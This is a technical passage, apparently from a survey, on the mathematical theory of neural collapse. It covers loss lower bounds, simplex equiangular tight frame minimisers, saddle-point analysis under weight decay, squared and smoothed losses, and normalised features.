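$$\mathcal{L} \ge \log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-\gamma}\big), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\langle w_c-\bar w,\, m_c\rangle .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average gap over all examples and all rival classes. Averaging over the examples in a class replaces their features with the class mean $\mu_c$, and we can replace $\mu_c$ with $m_c$ because the centred weights sum to zero.

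So the loss can be small only if the centred weights and the centred means have a large inner product. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this product:

$$\sum_c \langle w_c-\bar w,\, m_c\rangle \le \Big(\sum_c\lVert w_c-\bar w\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_c\lVert m_c\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Centring never increases a sum of squared lengths, and neither does averaging the features of a class. Hence

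$$\sum_c\lVert w_c-\bar w\rVert^2 = \sum_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2 - K\lVert\bar w\rVert^2 \le K\rho_W^2, \qquad \sum_c\lVert m_c\rVert^2 \le \frac1n\sum_{i,c}\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert^2 \le K\rho_H^2 .$$

Together these give $\gamma\le K\rho_H\rho_W/(K-1)$, and therefore

$$\mathcal{L} \ge \log\Big(1+(K-1)\exp\big(-\tfrac{K}{K-1}\,\rho_H\rho_W\big)\Big).$$

### What equality forces

An arrangement reaches the bound only if every inequality along the way is an equality, and each one imposes a condition.

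- The squared lengths lose nothing to averaging and centring. All examples of a class then have the same features, which is NC1, and both $\bar w$ and $\mu_G$ are zero.
- Cauchy-Schwarz is an equality. Each weight vector is then the same positive multiple of its class mean, $w_c = (\rho_W/\rho_H)\,\mu_c$, which is NC3.
- The average gap is the same for every example. Since $\bar w = 0$, this makes $\langle w_c,\mu_c\rangle$ the same for every class, so all class means have length $\rho_H$.
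- The gaps of each example are all equal. Each class mean then has the same inner product with every rival weight vector.

The weight vectors sum to zero, so the $K$ scores of an example also sum to zero. The score for its own class is $\rho_H\rho_W$, and the other $K-1$ scores are equal, so each must be $-\rho_H\rho_W/(K-1)$. The cosine between any two class means is therefore $-1/(K-1)$, which is NC2. Because all class means have the same length, the class with the highest score is also the one with the nearest mean, which is NC4.

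Conversely, a simplex ETF with these lengths satisfies every condition, and it fits into the feature space whenever $d\ge K-1$. So the global minimisers are exactly the collapsed simplexes, which differ only by a rotation. Adding a bias doesn't change this. The differences $b_c-b_k$ average to zero over all pairs, so the bound stays the same, and equality requires all the biases to be equal.

This explains NC1 in a way that the small-initialisation argument could not. When feature length is limited, any scatter within a class uses up some of it without widening the average gap, even in directions that the classifier ignores.

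### Three classes at a norm product of 4

In the simplex, each example scores 4 for its own class and $-2$ for each of the others, a gap of 6. The loss therefore equals the bound, $\log(1+2e^{-6})\approx 0.0049$.

With directions at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the middle class has a gap of 4 to both rivals, while each outer class has gaps of 4 and 8. The loss is 0.0243. Replacing each outer class's gaps with their average of 6 lowers it to 0.0153, and replacing all six gaps with their common average of 5.33 lowers it to 0.0096. The three directions do not sum to zero, so each feature vector includes a component common to all classes, which does nothing to separate them. Without that component, the average gap would be 6 and the loss 0.0049. In this example, uneven gaps account for about three quarters of the excess over 0.0049, and the shared component accounts for the rest.

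### Four proofs under four constraints

Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, studied a model with one free feature vector and one weight vector per class, all of length 1, and no bias. For $d\ge K-1$ they proved that at the minimum of the cross-entropy loss the features form a simplex ETF and each weight vector equals its feature vector. If the weights may have any length up to some $\alpha$, the best weights are $\alpha$ times the features. Because each class has only one feature vector, they assume NC1 rather than prove it.

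E and Wojtowytsch first let the scores of each example lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$, so that the loss of each example can be minimised separately. The best scores for an example of class $c$ are then $R\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$ in position $c$ and $-R/\sqrt{K(K-1)}$ elsewhere. These score vectors are the columns of the standard simplex matrix $M^\star$, multiplied by $R$. E and Wojtowytsch then considered features of length at most $R$, multiplied by a matrix $W$ that never lengthens a vector. Such a matrix cannot push two points further apart, so the features must be at least as far apart as the scores, which is possible only if they form a simplex of radius $R$.

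In January 2021, Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, bounded only averages of squared lengths:

$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac1N\sum_{i,c}\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(Wh_{i,c},\,c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1K\sum_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2\le E_W,\qquad \frac1N\sum_{i,c}\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert^2\le E_H .$$

They called this the layer-peeled model. For balanced classes they proved that every global minimiser has $h_{i,c}=\sqrt{E_H/E_W}\,w_c$ and that the $w_c$ form a simplex ETF. The derivation above also covers this case, with $\sqrt{E_H}$ replacing $\rho_H$ and $\sqrt{E_W}$ replacing $\rho_W$, because it uses the lengths only through their average squares.

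| Work | Free variables | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Steinerberger | one feature vector and one weight vector per class | every vector has length 1 |
| E and Wojtowytsch | any bounded feature function, and $W$ | features no longer than $R$; $W$ lengthens no vector |
| Fang and colleagues | $N$ feature vectors, and $W$ | limits on the average squared lengths |
| Graf and colleagues | $N$ feature vectors, and $W$ | features no longer than $\rho_H$; each $w_c$ no longer than $\rho_W$, or a given $\lVert W\rVert_F$ |

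The choice among these constraints affects the minimiser's shape only when class sizes differ. E and Wojtowytsch's minimiser does not depend on class sizes, because their bound on $W$ holds separately in every direction. In the layer-peeled model, a single constraint limits the combined size of the weight vectors for all classes, so large classes can have longer vectors at the expense of small ones. The small classes' weight vectors may then merge, which Fang and colleagues called minority collapse.

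Fang and colleagues based their constraint on weight decay. A network that minimises the penalised loss also minimises the plain loss among networks with the same norms. They then assumed that limiting the weights of the lower layers restricts the features to roughly a ball, as measured by average squared length. To support this, they proved that for three or more classes collapse does not occur if the limit on features uses the sum of $q$-th powers of the entries for any $q\ne2$. This is weak support, because it chooses the constraint that gives the observed answer. E and Wojtowytsch were more doubtful. They argued that the Euclidean norm suits $W$ because rotation-invariant random initialisation and gradient descent both respect Euclidean geometry. But the layers below apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and it is unclear whether Euclidean length describes what those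 layers can produce.

Some later methods avoid the question by building fixed length into the loss. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) studies a loss on features and weights rescaled to unit length. The simplex also minimises the classification part of this loss, and it is the only minimiser up to rotation and relabelling of the classes.

The result extends to other losses built on the same softmax probabilities. Fang and colleagues allowed any loss that adds a nonincreasing convex function of the correct class's probability to a nondecreasing convex function of each wrong class's probability. The simplex remains a global minimiser if $\sqrt{E_HE_W}$ is large enough (above about 6 for ten classes). It is the only global minimiser under slightly stronger conditions on the functions.

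### The same geometry without a classifier

Supervised contrastive training has no weight vectors. It compares the features of examples within a batch and rewards high inner products between examples of the same class relative to all others. For an example $i$ in a batch $B$, let $P_i$ be the other examples of its class in the batch. Its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{\langle h_i,h_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k\in B,\,k\ne i}e^{\langle h_i,h_k\rangle}} .$$

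Graf and colleagues placed all features on a sphere of radius $\rho_H$ and summed this loss over every possible batch of a fixed size of at least three. For balanced classes and $d\ge K-1$, they proved that the total is smallest exactly when each class collapses to a point and the points form a simplex.

This is harder to prove than the cross-entropy case because no arrangement is best for every batch. A batch that happens to contain only two of three classes has its lowest loss when those two lie at opposite poles, 180 degrees apart, while a batch with all three favours other angles. Graf and colleagues therefore grouped the terms by how many examples of a class the batch contains, and applied Jensen's inequality within each group. This reduces the loss to sums of inner products. With balanced classes, every pair of examples from different classes gets the same total weight across batches,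 so the repulsion depends only on

$$\sum_{\text{different classes}}\langle h_i,h_j\rangle = \Big\lVert\sum_i h_i\Big\rVert^2 - \sum_c\lVert n\mu_c\rVert^2 \ \ge\ -\frac{N^2}{K}\,\rho_H^2 .$$

Equality requires the features to sum to zero and each class to be a single point. The equal angles come from the equality conditions in Jensen's inequality, as before. To check the theorem, Graf and colleagues minimised the loss over 12 free points on a circle, divided into three classes, using all 167,960 batches of nine. The average loss reached 12.12016, compared with a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

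Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for a contrastive loss that compares each example with the whole training set. In both versions, if one then trains a linear classifier on the collapsed features, its best weights point along the class means, by the cross-entropy theorem. Self-duality can therefore follow from the geometry of the features without training $W$ and $H$ jointly.

### When the features are not free

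All these proofs allow each example's features to move independently. E and Wojtowytsch gave two examples of networks with one hidden layer where the inputs constrain the outputs too much to allow this.

In one example, the inputs are numbers, with one class between $-2$ and $-1$ and the other between 1 and 2. The network is very wide and has ReLU units, which output $\max(t,0)$. Under technical conditions, gradient descent turns such a network toward a maximum-margin classifier. E and Wojtowytsch found all the maximum-margin classifiers for this example, which form a family with a parameter $b$ between 0 and 1. In each, the score rises with distance from the boundary, and the score at input 2 is $(2+b)/(1+b)$ times the score at input 1, a ratio between 1.5 and 2. The scores within a class therefore stay spread out however long training lasts, although the network could represent a function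 that is constant on each class.

The other example has three inputs, $-1$, 0 and 1, with the outer two in the same class, and a network of three units whose response levels off for large inputs. When trained by gradient flow on an exponential loss, the network gives the outer points equal scores in the limit only if one has twice the weight of the other in the data. With equal weights, their scores differ by $\log 2\approx0.69$ in the limit. This is a milder failure, because both scores grow without limit and the difference becomes negligible in comparison.

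Because the last two layers of a deep network are a shallow network, E and Wojtowytsch concluded that a class may fail to collapse at the output unless the layers below have already arranged its data in a suitable shape. The free-features model leaves out what those lower layers do.

Most standard networks also restrict the features more simply. A ResNet applies ReLU just before the classifier, so every feature coordinate is zero or positive and two class means can never be more than 90 degrees apart. In the theorem's simplex, they are 96.4 degrees apart with ten classes and 90.6 with a hundred. Graf and colleagues noticed that the angles were clearly smaller than the theorem's on CIFAR10 but almost equal to them on CIFAR100, as the 90-degree limit would predict. However, they measured angles from the origin, whereas NC2 concerns class means measured from their centre.

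The lower bound is easy to adapt to class means whose inner products are all at least zero. In that case $\sum_c\lVert m_c\rVert^2$ is at most $(K-1)\rho_H^2$, and the largest possible average gap falls from $\frac{K}{K-1}\rho_H\rho_W$ to $\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\,\rho_H\rho_W$. Orthogonal class means reach this value if $d\ge K$, and after centring they still form a simplex ETF, the pattern that Papyan and colleagues measured. With three classes and $\rho_H\rho_W=4$, the minimum loss rises from 0.0049 to 0.0148.

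### The best arrangement and the one training reaches

These proofs do not describe the path of training. E and Wojtowytsch acknowledge this limit, and Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, made it their main criticism of the earlier proofs. The loss is not convex in $W$ and $H$ together, so knowing its global minimisers does not explain why gradient descent reaches one. Zhu and colleagues also objected that the proofs impose hard limits on length, whereas practitioners use weight decay.

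Gradient flow can fail to minimise the loss even in a small case. Suppose there are three classes with one example each, and classes 2 and 3 start with identical features and identical weight vectors. Their gradients are then identical too, so gradient flow keeps them identical. The network can assign the correct class a probability of at most 1/2 on the examples from these two classes, so the average loss never falls below $\frac23\log2\approx0.46$, however large the features and weights grow. A random start almost never has this exact symmetry, but a theorem about minimisers cannot exclude a path that comes close to such a point and stalls there.

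With free features, gradient descent seems to find the minimum. Graf and colleagues ran it on 300 free points in the plane, with lengths of at most 1 and a penalty on the weights, and the final loss closely matched the theoretical minimum across a range of penalty strengths. A real network, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10 with cross-entropy, ended further from the minimum. After 100,000 iterations its loss was 0.000248, against a theoretical minimum of 0.0000764. Five times as many iterations only lowered it to 0.000227, still about three times the minimum. The classifier's weight vectors reached the simplex angles on average, while the features deviated slightly. Under the contrastive loss, the class means came closer to a simplex than under cross-entropy, and the examples lay closer to their means.

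Because the two losses have the same best feature geometry, that difference must come from training or from what the network can represent. Graf and colleagues made the difference clearer by replacing a growing share of training labels with random ones, which leaves the minimum unchanged when features are free. With cross-entropy, the number of iterations needed to fit all the labels grew roughly in proportion to the share of random ones, but it grew much faster with the contrastive loss. On CIFAR10, the network trained with the contrastive loss no longer reached zero training error once more than 80% of the labels were random.

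## From 2021: weight decay and the shape of the loss surface

In May 2021, Zhu and colleagues addressed their own objections to the earlier proofs by adding weight decay to the free-features model and studying all its critical points, where the gradient is zero. They proved that at every critical point except the collapsed simplex, the loss decreases in some direction. This suggests that collapse doesn't require starting near zero or following a particular optimization path.

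### Cross-entropy with weight decay

The model keeps the features free and adds a penalty on each group of variables:

$$f(W,H,b) = \frac1N\sum_{i,c}\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(Wh_{i,c}+b,\,c) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2 .$$

In a real network, weight decay acts on the weights of the lower layers rather than on the features $H$. Zhu and colleagues defend the penalty on $H$ by noting that, for bounded inputs, small weights can only produce small features.

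Their theorem on minimisers assumes equal class sizes and $d\ge K$. Every global minimiser then satisfies

$$h_{i,c} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{n\lambda_H}}\;w_c ,$$

and the weight vectors $w_c$ form a simplex ETF. All entries of the bias are equal, and they are zero if $\lambda_b>0$.

The lower bound for capped lengths leads to the same result and also gives the simplex's size. Let $\rho_W$ and $\rho_H$ be the root-mean-square lengths of the weight and feature vectors, and let $t=\rho_W\rho_H$. For a given $t$, the loss is at least $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-Kt/(K-1)})$, and only the simplex attains this value. The penalties on $W$ and $H$ add up to $\frac12K\lambda_W\rho_W^2+\frac12N\lambda_H\rho_H^2$, which is at least $\kappa t$, where

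$$\kappa = K\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}.$$

It remains to choose the number $t$ that minimises

$$\log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-Kt/(K-1)}\big)+\kappa t .$$

At $t=0$ the loss falls at rate 1 and the penalty rises at rate $\kappa$, and the loss falls more slowly as $t$ grows. So if $\kappa<1$ the best $t$ is positive and the minimiser is a simplex, but if $\kappa\ge1$ the only minimiser is $W=H=0$, which gives every class the same probability. Zhu and colleagues do not state this condition. Their proof shows that the best weights are finite but not that they are nonzero, so the theorem needs the extra assumption $\kappa<1$.

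### Every other resting point has a way down

Because $f$ is not convex, gradient descent could stop at a local minimum that is not global. Zhu and colleagues proved that $f$ has no such minima if $d>K$ and the classes are equal in size. Each critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) is then either a global minimiser or a strict saddle, where the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue.

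The smallest example has one weight $w$, one feature $h$ and a target score of 1:

$$\tfrac12(wh-1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w^2+h^2).$$

The gradient is zero at the origin. Changing just one of $w$ and $h$ from there increases the penalty but leaves the score $wh$ at zero. Changing both together, with $w=h=x$, gives a loss of $\frac12-(1-\lambda)x^2+\frac12x^4$. If $\lambda<1$, this loss falls as $x$ moves away from zero, so the origin is a strict saddle, and the minimisers are $w=h=\pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$.

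The proof extends this picture to matrices. It begins by rewriting the problem in terms of the product $Z=WH$. Any matrix $Z$ is a sum $\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$, in which the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the $v_i$ are too, and the numbers $\sigma_i\ge0$ are the singular values. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, $\lVert Z\rVert_*$. For single numbers, $\frac{\lambda_W}{2}w^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}h^2$ is at least $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,|wh|$, with equality when the two terms match. The matrix version is

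$$\min_{WH=Z}\ \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2=\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,\lVert Z\rVert_* .$$

Write $g$ for the average cross-entropy as a function of the scores. The problem becomes

$$\min_{Z,b}\ g(Z+b\mathbf 1_N^\top)+\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\,\lVert Z\rVert_*+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2 ,$$

which is convex, so any point that satisfies its optimality conditions is a global minimiser.

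Let $G$ be the gradient of $g$ with respect to the scores, a $K\times N$ matrix. Each direction $u_iv_i^\top$ carries a penalty of $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ per unit of singular value. At the optimum, the marginal reduction in $g$ from every direction in use must equal this penalty, and the marginal reduction from any unused direction must not exceed it. The condition on unused directions means that no singular value of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$.

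A critical point of the original problem satisfies $GH^\top=-\lambda_WW$ and $W^\top G=-\lambda_HH$. Multiplying these by $W^\top$ and $H^\top$ and comparing gives

$$\lambda_WW^\top W=\lambda_HHH^\top ,$$

and together these equations guarantee that gain equals price in every direction in use. A critical point can therefore fail to be a global minimiser only because some unused direction $uv^\top$ offers a gain $\sigma$ above the price. The gradient does not reveal this gain, for the same reason as at the origin of the small example: extra weights have no effect without features to act on, and extra features have none without weights.

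This is where the spare dimension comes in. Because $W$ has $K$ rows and $d>K$ columns, there is a unit vector $a$ with $Wa=0$, and the balance equation gives $H^\top a=0$ as well. Take $u$ and $v$ to be the unit vectors that belong to the largest singular value $\sigma$ of $G$, and change both factors along $a$:

$$W+\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}\Big)^{1/4}ua^\top,\qquad H-\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H}\Big)^{1/4}av^\top .$$

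The cross terms vanish, so the scores change by exactly $-\varepsilon^2uv^\top$. To order $\varepsilon^2$, the loss falls by $\varepsilon^2\sigma$ and the penalty rises by $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$. The total therefore falls for small enough $\varepsilon$ whenever $\sigma > \sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$.

The construction applies to the three-class start on which gradient flow stalled, with classes 2 and 3 identical. Suppose there is one example per class and both penalties equal $\lambda$. Moving $w_2$ and $h_2$ by $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ along the unused direction $a$, and $w_3$ and $h_3$ by the same amount in the opposite direction, lowers the average loss by $\varepsilon^2/3$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda\varepsilon^2$. The merged arrangement is therefore a strict saddle whenever $\lambda<1/3$, which is the condition $\kappa<1$ for this case.

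Earlier results in optimisation theory show that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles. Zhu and colleagues combined these results with their own theorem to conclude that gradient descent reaches a collapsed simplex. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, the argument for escaping saddles uses only the fact that cross-entropy is smooth and convex in the scores. The argument also does not require equal class sizes, which matter only for the shape of the minimiser.

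### As many feature dimensions as classes

The condition $d>K$ excludes the case $d=K$, which is of practical interest. If the classifier always ends as a simplex, one can fix it as a simplex from the start and set $d=K$. Zhu and colleagues found that setting $d=K$ removes about 21% of a ResNet18's parameters with no loss of accuracy on MNIST. They conjectured that the saddle theorem still holds when $d=K$.

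Gu and Shen (2024) confirmed this for both cross-entropy and squared loss in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d = K*. Under cross-entropy, each column of $G$ is the gradient with respect to one example's scores, which equals the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, divided by $N$. The entries of both vectors sum to 1, so every column of $G$ sums to zero. Since $W=-GH^\top/\lambda_W$ at a critical point, the $K$ weight vectors also sum to zero. They therefore span at most $K-1$ dimensions, which leaves an unused direction $a$ even when $d=K$.

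Errors under squared loss need not sum to zero, so $W$ can have full rank. But if $W$ is square and invertible, the critical-point equations give $GG^\top=\lambda_W\lambda_HI$. Every singular value of $G$ then equals $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$, so the critical point is a global minimiser.

### Squared loss and the shrinking output

With the same penalties, squared loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert WH+b\mathbf 1_N^\top-Y\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2 ,$$

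and Tirer and Bruna and Zhou and colleagues worked out its minimisers independently. The nuclear norm makes this easy to do by hand. Leave out the bias at first. Because $YY^\top=nI$, the label matrix has $K$ singular values, all equal to $\sqrt n$. The best $Z$ keeps the directions of $Y$ and chooses each singular value $\sigma$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12(\sigma-\sqrt n)^2+N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}\;\sigma .$$

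The answer is $\sigma=\sqrt n\,(1-\kappa)$ if $\kappa<1$, and zero otherwise. The output is thus the label matrix multiplied by

$$1-\kappa=1-K\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H},$$

and the whole solution vanishes once $\kappa$ reaches 1. All examples of a class have the same label, so they have the same column in $Z$. Their features then coincide as well, because the cheapest factorisation has no component that $W$ ignores. This gives NC1.

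Zhou and colleagues contrast this with cross-entropy, where in their account the minimiser collapses whatever the penalties. In fact both losses have the same threshold, and the resemblance goes further. Under squared loss with an unpenalised bias, the best scores for an example of class $c$ are

$$(1-\kappa)\,e_c+\tfrac{\kappa}{K}\mathbf 1 .$$

Under cross-entropy, the optimal probabilities are the same vector. For either loss, the gradient is the prediction minus the label, divided by $N$, and the optimality conditions determine the size of this difference.

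The table shows ten classes with 5,000 examples each, the size of CIFAR10, and equal penalties on $W$ and $H$.

| $\lambda_W=\lambda_H$ | $\kappa$ | Output scale $1-\kappa$ | Score (squared loss) or probability (cross-entropy) of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.0005 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.0015 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.10 |

These are not predictions for a CIFAR10 network with weight decay of 0.0005, because that network has no direct penalty on its features. The feature penalty here is a sum over all examples, while the loss is an average, so $\kappa$ grows with the amount of data. At a penalty of 0.0005, the solution for ten classes is zero once each class has at least 40,000 examples. With the same penalty, $\kappa$ would be about 12 for the 2020 version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of 600 images. A sensible $\lambda_H$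 must therefore be far smaller than ordinary weight decay, and Zhu and colleagues used 0.00001 when they trained networks with a feature penalty.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the squared loss also has a benign surface, with only global minimisers and strict saddles as critical points, for any $d$ without a bias and for $d>K$ with one. To study how steep the surface is, they fixed the classifier at a simplex and plotted the loss for one example as its feature vector changed in length and angle. The squared loss changed steeply with length and very little with angle, although only the angle affects the predicted class. Cross-entropy showed the reverse over a large region.

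When there are many classes, practitioners often rescale squared loss by giving the correct class more weight and a target $M$ larger than 1. This rescaling brought the plot closer to that of cross-entropy. A larger target also raises the threshold at which the solution vanishes to $\kappa=M$, because the singular values of the labels become $M\sqrt n$. Zhou and colleagues warn that plotting only two coordinates drastically simplifies a surface with so many dimensions.

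### Why the bias decides between a simplex and a right-angled frame

Without a bias, $WH$ keeps all $K$ singular directions of the labels, with equal strength. The class means then have equal lengths and satisfy $\langle\mu_c,\mu_{c'}\rangle=0$ for different classes, an arrangement that Tirer and Bruna call an orthogonal frame. An unpenalised bias takes the value $\frac1K\mathbf 1$, the average label. $WH$ then fits the centred labels, which have only $K-1$ non-zero singular values, all equal, so the class means form a simplex.

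Squared loss has a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the average target over classes is $1/K$. If no bias provides this average, the weights and features must do so through a component that all classes share. Cross-entropy needs no such component because it depends only on differences between class scores, so its minimiser is a simplex with or without a bias.

Subtracting the global mean turns an orthogonal frame into a simplex, so NC2 holds in both cases. But without a bias, each weight vector is parallel to the uncentred class mean $\mu_c$, not the centred mean $m_c$. The usual NC3 measure then stays at $2-2\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$, about 0.10 for ten classes, however long training lasts.

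For a penalised bias, Zhou and colleagues showed that the simplex persists exactly as long as $\lambda_b\le\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. Beyond that, the inner products of the class means are proportional to the entries of

$$I-\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_b(1-\kappa)}\,\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{K},$$

which approaches the identity as $\lambda_b$ grows. In the example with $\kappa=0.35$, the limit is $\lambda_b=0.55$, more than a thousand times ordinary weight decay. At $\lambda_b=1$, the angle between class means is 93.3 degrees, between the simplex's 96.4 and the frame's 90.

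### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing replaces the label $e_c$ in cross-entropy with $(1-\delta)e_c+\frac{\delta}{K}\mathbf 1$, which discourages extreme confidence. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of an example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class and $\gamma\ge0$ is a setting, so that easy examples count for less. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, gave one argument for these and plain cross-entropy. They require a function $\phi$ with

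$$\ell(z,c)\ \ge\ \phi\Big(\sum_{k\ne c}(z_k-z_c)\Big),$$

where equality holds only if all the wrong classes have equal scores. This takes the place of Jensen's inequality in the earlier proofs. They also require $\phi(x)+a|x|$ to have exactly one minimiser, at some $x\le0$, for every $a>0$, so that the penalty picks out a single best gap between right and wrong scores. All three losses meet both requirements, and the minimiser is the collapsed simplex.

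The label smoothing loss is convex in the scores, so the escape argument applies to its whole surface. Focal loss is not convex for badly misclassified examples, and Zhou et al. could rule out spurious minima only near the global solution.

The size of the smoothed solution again follows from the optimality conditions. The best probabilities for class $c$ are

$$(1-\delta-\kappa)\,e_c+\frac{\delta+\kappa}{K}\mathbf 1 ,$$

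so smoothing and weight decay simply add. With $\kappa=0.35$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right class receives 0.59 instead of 0.68. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) gives closed-form minimisers for both losses and reports that networks reach low error and collapse sooner with smoothing. The suggested reason is that smoothing pushes the scores of all wrong classes toward a common value, as the simplex requires.

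Zhou and colleagues concluded that cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and squared loss lead to "largely identical features" on the training data when the network is large and trained for a long time. The model supports this conclusion for the shape of the features, but not for their scale, which changes with the loss and the penalties, nor for squared loss without a bias.

### Features of fixed length

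Many training methods rescale each feature vector to length 1 before the classifier. In *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied the unconstrained-features model with $\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert=\lVert w_c\rVert=1$ and scores $\tau\langle w_k,h_{i,c}\rangle$, where $\tau>0$ is the temperature. The model has no penalties because the lengths are fixed. They proved that under cross-entropy the only global minimisers are collapsed simplexes, and that all other critical points are strict saddles with a downhill direction along the spheres.

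The proof needed new work because the nuclear norm no longer applies. A sphere constraint acts like a separate penalty on each vector, and the penalty's strength depends on the gradient at that point, so it is not the same for all directions.

On the sphere, the choice of loss matters again. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between right and wrong scores, which is $\log 91\approx4.51$ for $K=10$ and $\delta=0.1$. A simplex gives a gap of $\frac{10}{9}\tau$, which is too large once $\tau$ exceeds 4.06. When $d\ge K$, there is a direction that the classifier ignores, and tilting the features away from their weight vectors along it reduces the gap. Two examples of the same class can tilt in opposite directions and both have the lowest possible loss, so some global minimisers lack NC1. Weight decay on free features rules these out, because the tilt would make the features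 longer than they need to be.

### Other label vectors

So far every class had the label $e_c$, but squared loss accepts any $K$ target vectors. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, asked which of the four properties depend on this choice. NC1 does not, because when the classes are the same size, replacing every feature vector by its class mean never raises the loss, and it lowers the penalty unless the vectors in each class are already identical. An unpenalised bias always equals the average label, so it centres the labels.

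NC2 depends on the labels. Let $s_1,s_2,\dots$ be the singular values of the $K\times K$ matrix of centred label vectors. In the squared-loss solution with equal classes and an unpenalised bias, each $s_i$ is reduced to $s_i-\kappa$, or to zero if $s_i\le\kappa$. The class means therefore keep the geometry of the labels, except that weaker directions shrink proportionally more. Suppose four classes form two pairs, and the labels have singular value 1 in the direction between the pairs and 0.3 in the directions within them. At $\kappa=0.35$, the class means within each pair merge. With one-hot labels, all the nonzero $s_i$ equal 1, which is why the class means form a simplex.

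Massion and colleagues leave open which labels give NC2 in general. In this balanced case with a free bias, the singular values imply that the means form a simplex exactly when the centred labels do and $\kappa$ is small enough. This covers smoothed labels, whose centred singular values all equal $1-\delta$.

NC3 is the most sensitive to the choice of labels. If all labels are rotated or reflected by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, the minimiser changes from $(W,H,b)$ to $(QW,H,Qb)$, so the weights change but the features do not. With labels $-e_c$, for example, every weight vector points directly away from its class mean, and the NC3 measure takes its largest value, 4. The balance equation $\lambda_WW^\top W=\lambda_HHH^\top$ holds for any labels, and Massion and colleagues propose it as a weaker form of self-duality. The familiar alignment of weights and means is thus partly a result of the convention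 that the label for class $c$ has a 1 in position $c$.

### Does the algorithm still matter?

Zhu and colleagues concluded from the saddle theorem that collapse does not depend on the training algorithm, provided that the algorithm can escape strict saddles. They supported this by reporting collapse with three different optimisers. The argument is sound within the model, but it relies on the penalties. Without them, the outcome under squared loss depends on the algorithm and its starting point.

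Some optimisers also change the objective. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, and its variant AdamW applies weight decay outside this rescaling. The points AdamW converges to are generally not critical points of $f$, so the theorem does not cover them. Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the choice of optimiser matters for collapse.

A larger gap separates $W$ and $H$ from the parameters of a network. Let $\theta$ again be the parameters below the classifier and $J_i$ the sensitivity of the $i$-th example's features to them. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $\sum_iJ_i^\top\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial h_i$. This sum can be zero even when the derivatives $\partial\mathcal L/\partial h_i$ are not, so a network can have critical points that the model lacks. A simple case is an example for which every ReLU unit in the last hidden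 layer outputs zero and stays at zero under small changes to $\theta$. Its $J_i$ is zero, and neither the first nor the second derivatives of the loss give a direction that would make its features nonzero.

Depth alone can also create a bad minimum. Add a third factor to the small example:

$$\tfrac12(w_3w_2w_1-1)^2+\tfrac\lambda2(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2).$$

Near the origin, the product of three small numbers is too small to offset the penalty. The Hessian at the origin is $\lambda I$, so the origin is a local minimum for every $\lambda>0$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the loss is 0.5 there and 0.015 at $w_1=w_2=w_3=1$. Gradient descent that starts close enough to the origin converges to it, whereas with two factors it would escape.

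Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that treating features as free variables assumes a favourable loss surface for the layers below, and that deep networks can be very hard to train. They add that successful designs such as ResNet help by carrying the structure of the input from layer to layer, which is in tension with a last layer that keeps only the class. They offer networks that collapse on random labels as evidence that large networks come close enough to the unconstrained-features model. Even if they do, the training algorithm affects how a network handles new images, because many networks share the same collapsed training features but differ on other inputs.

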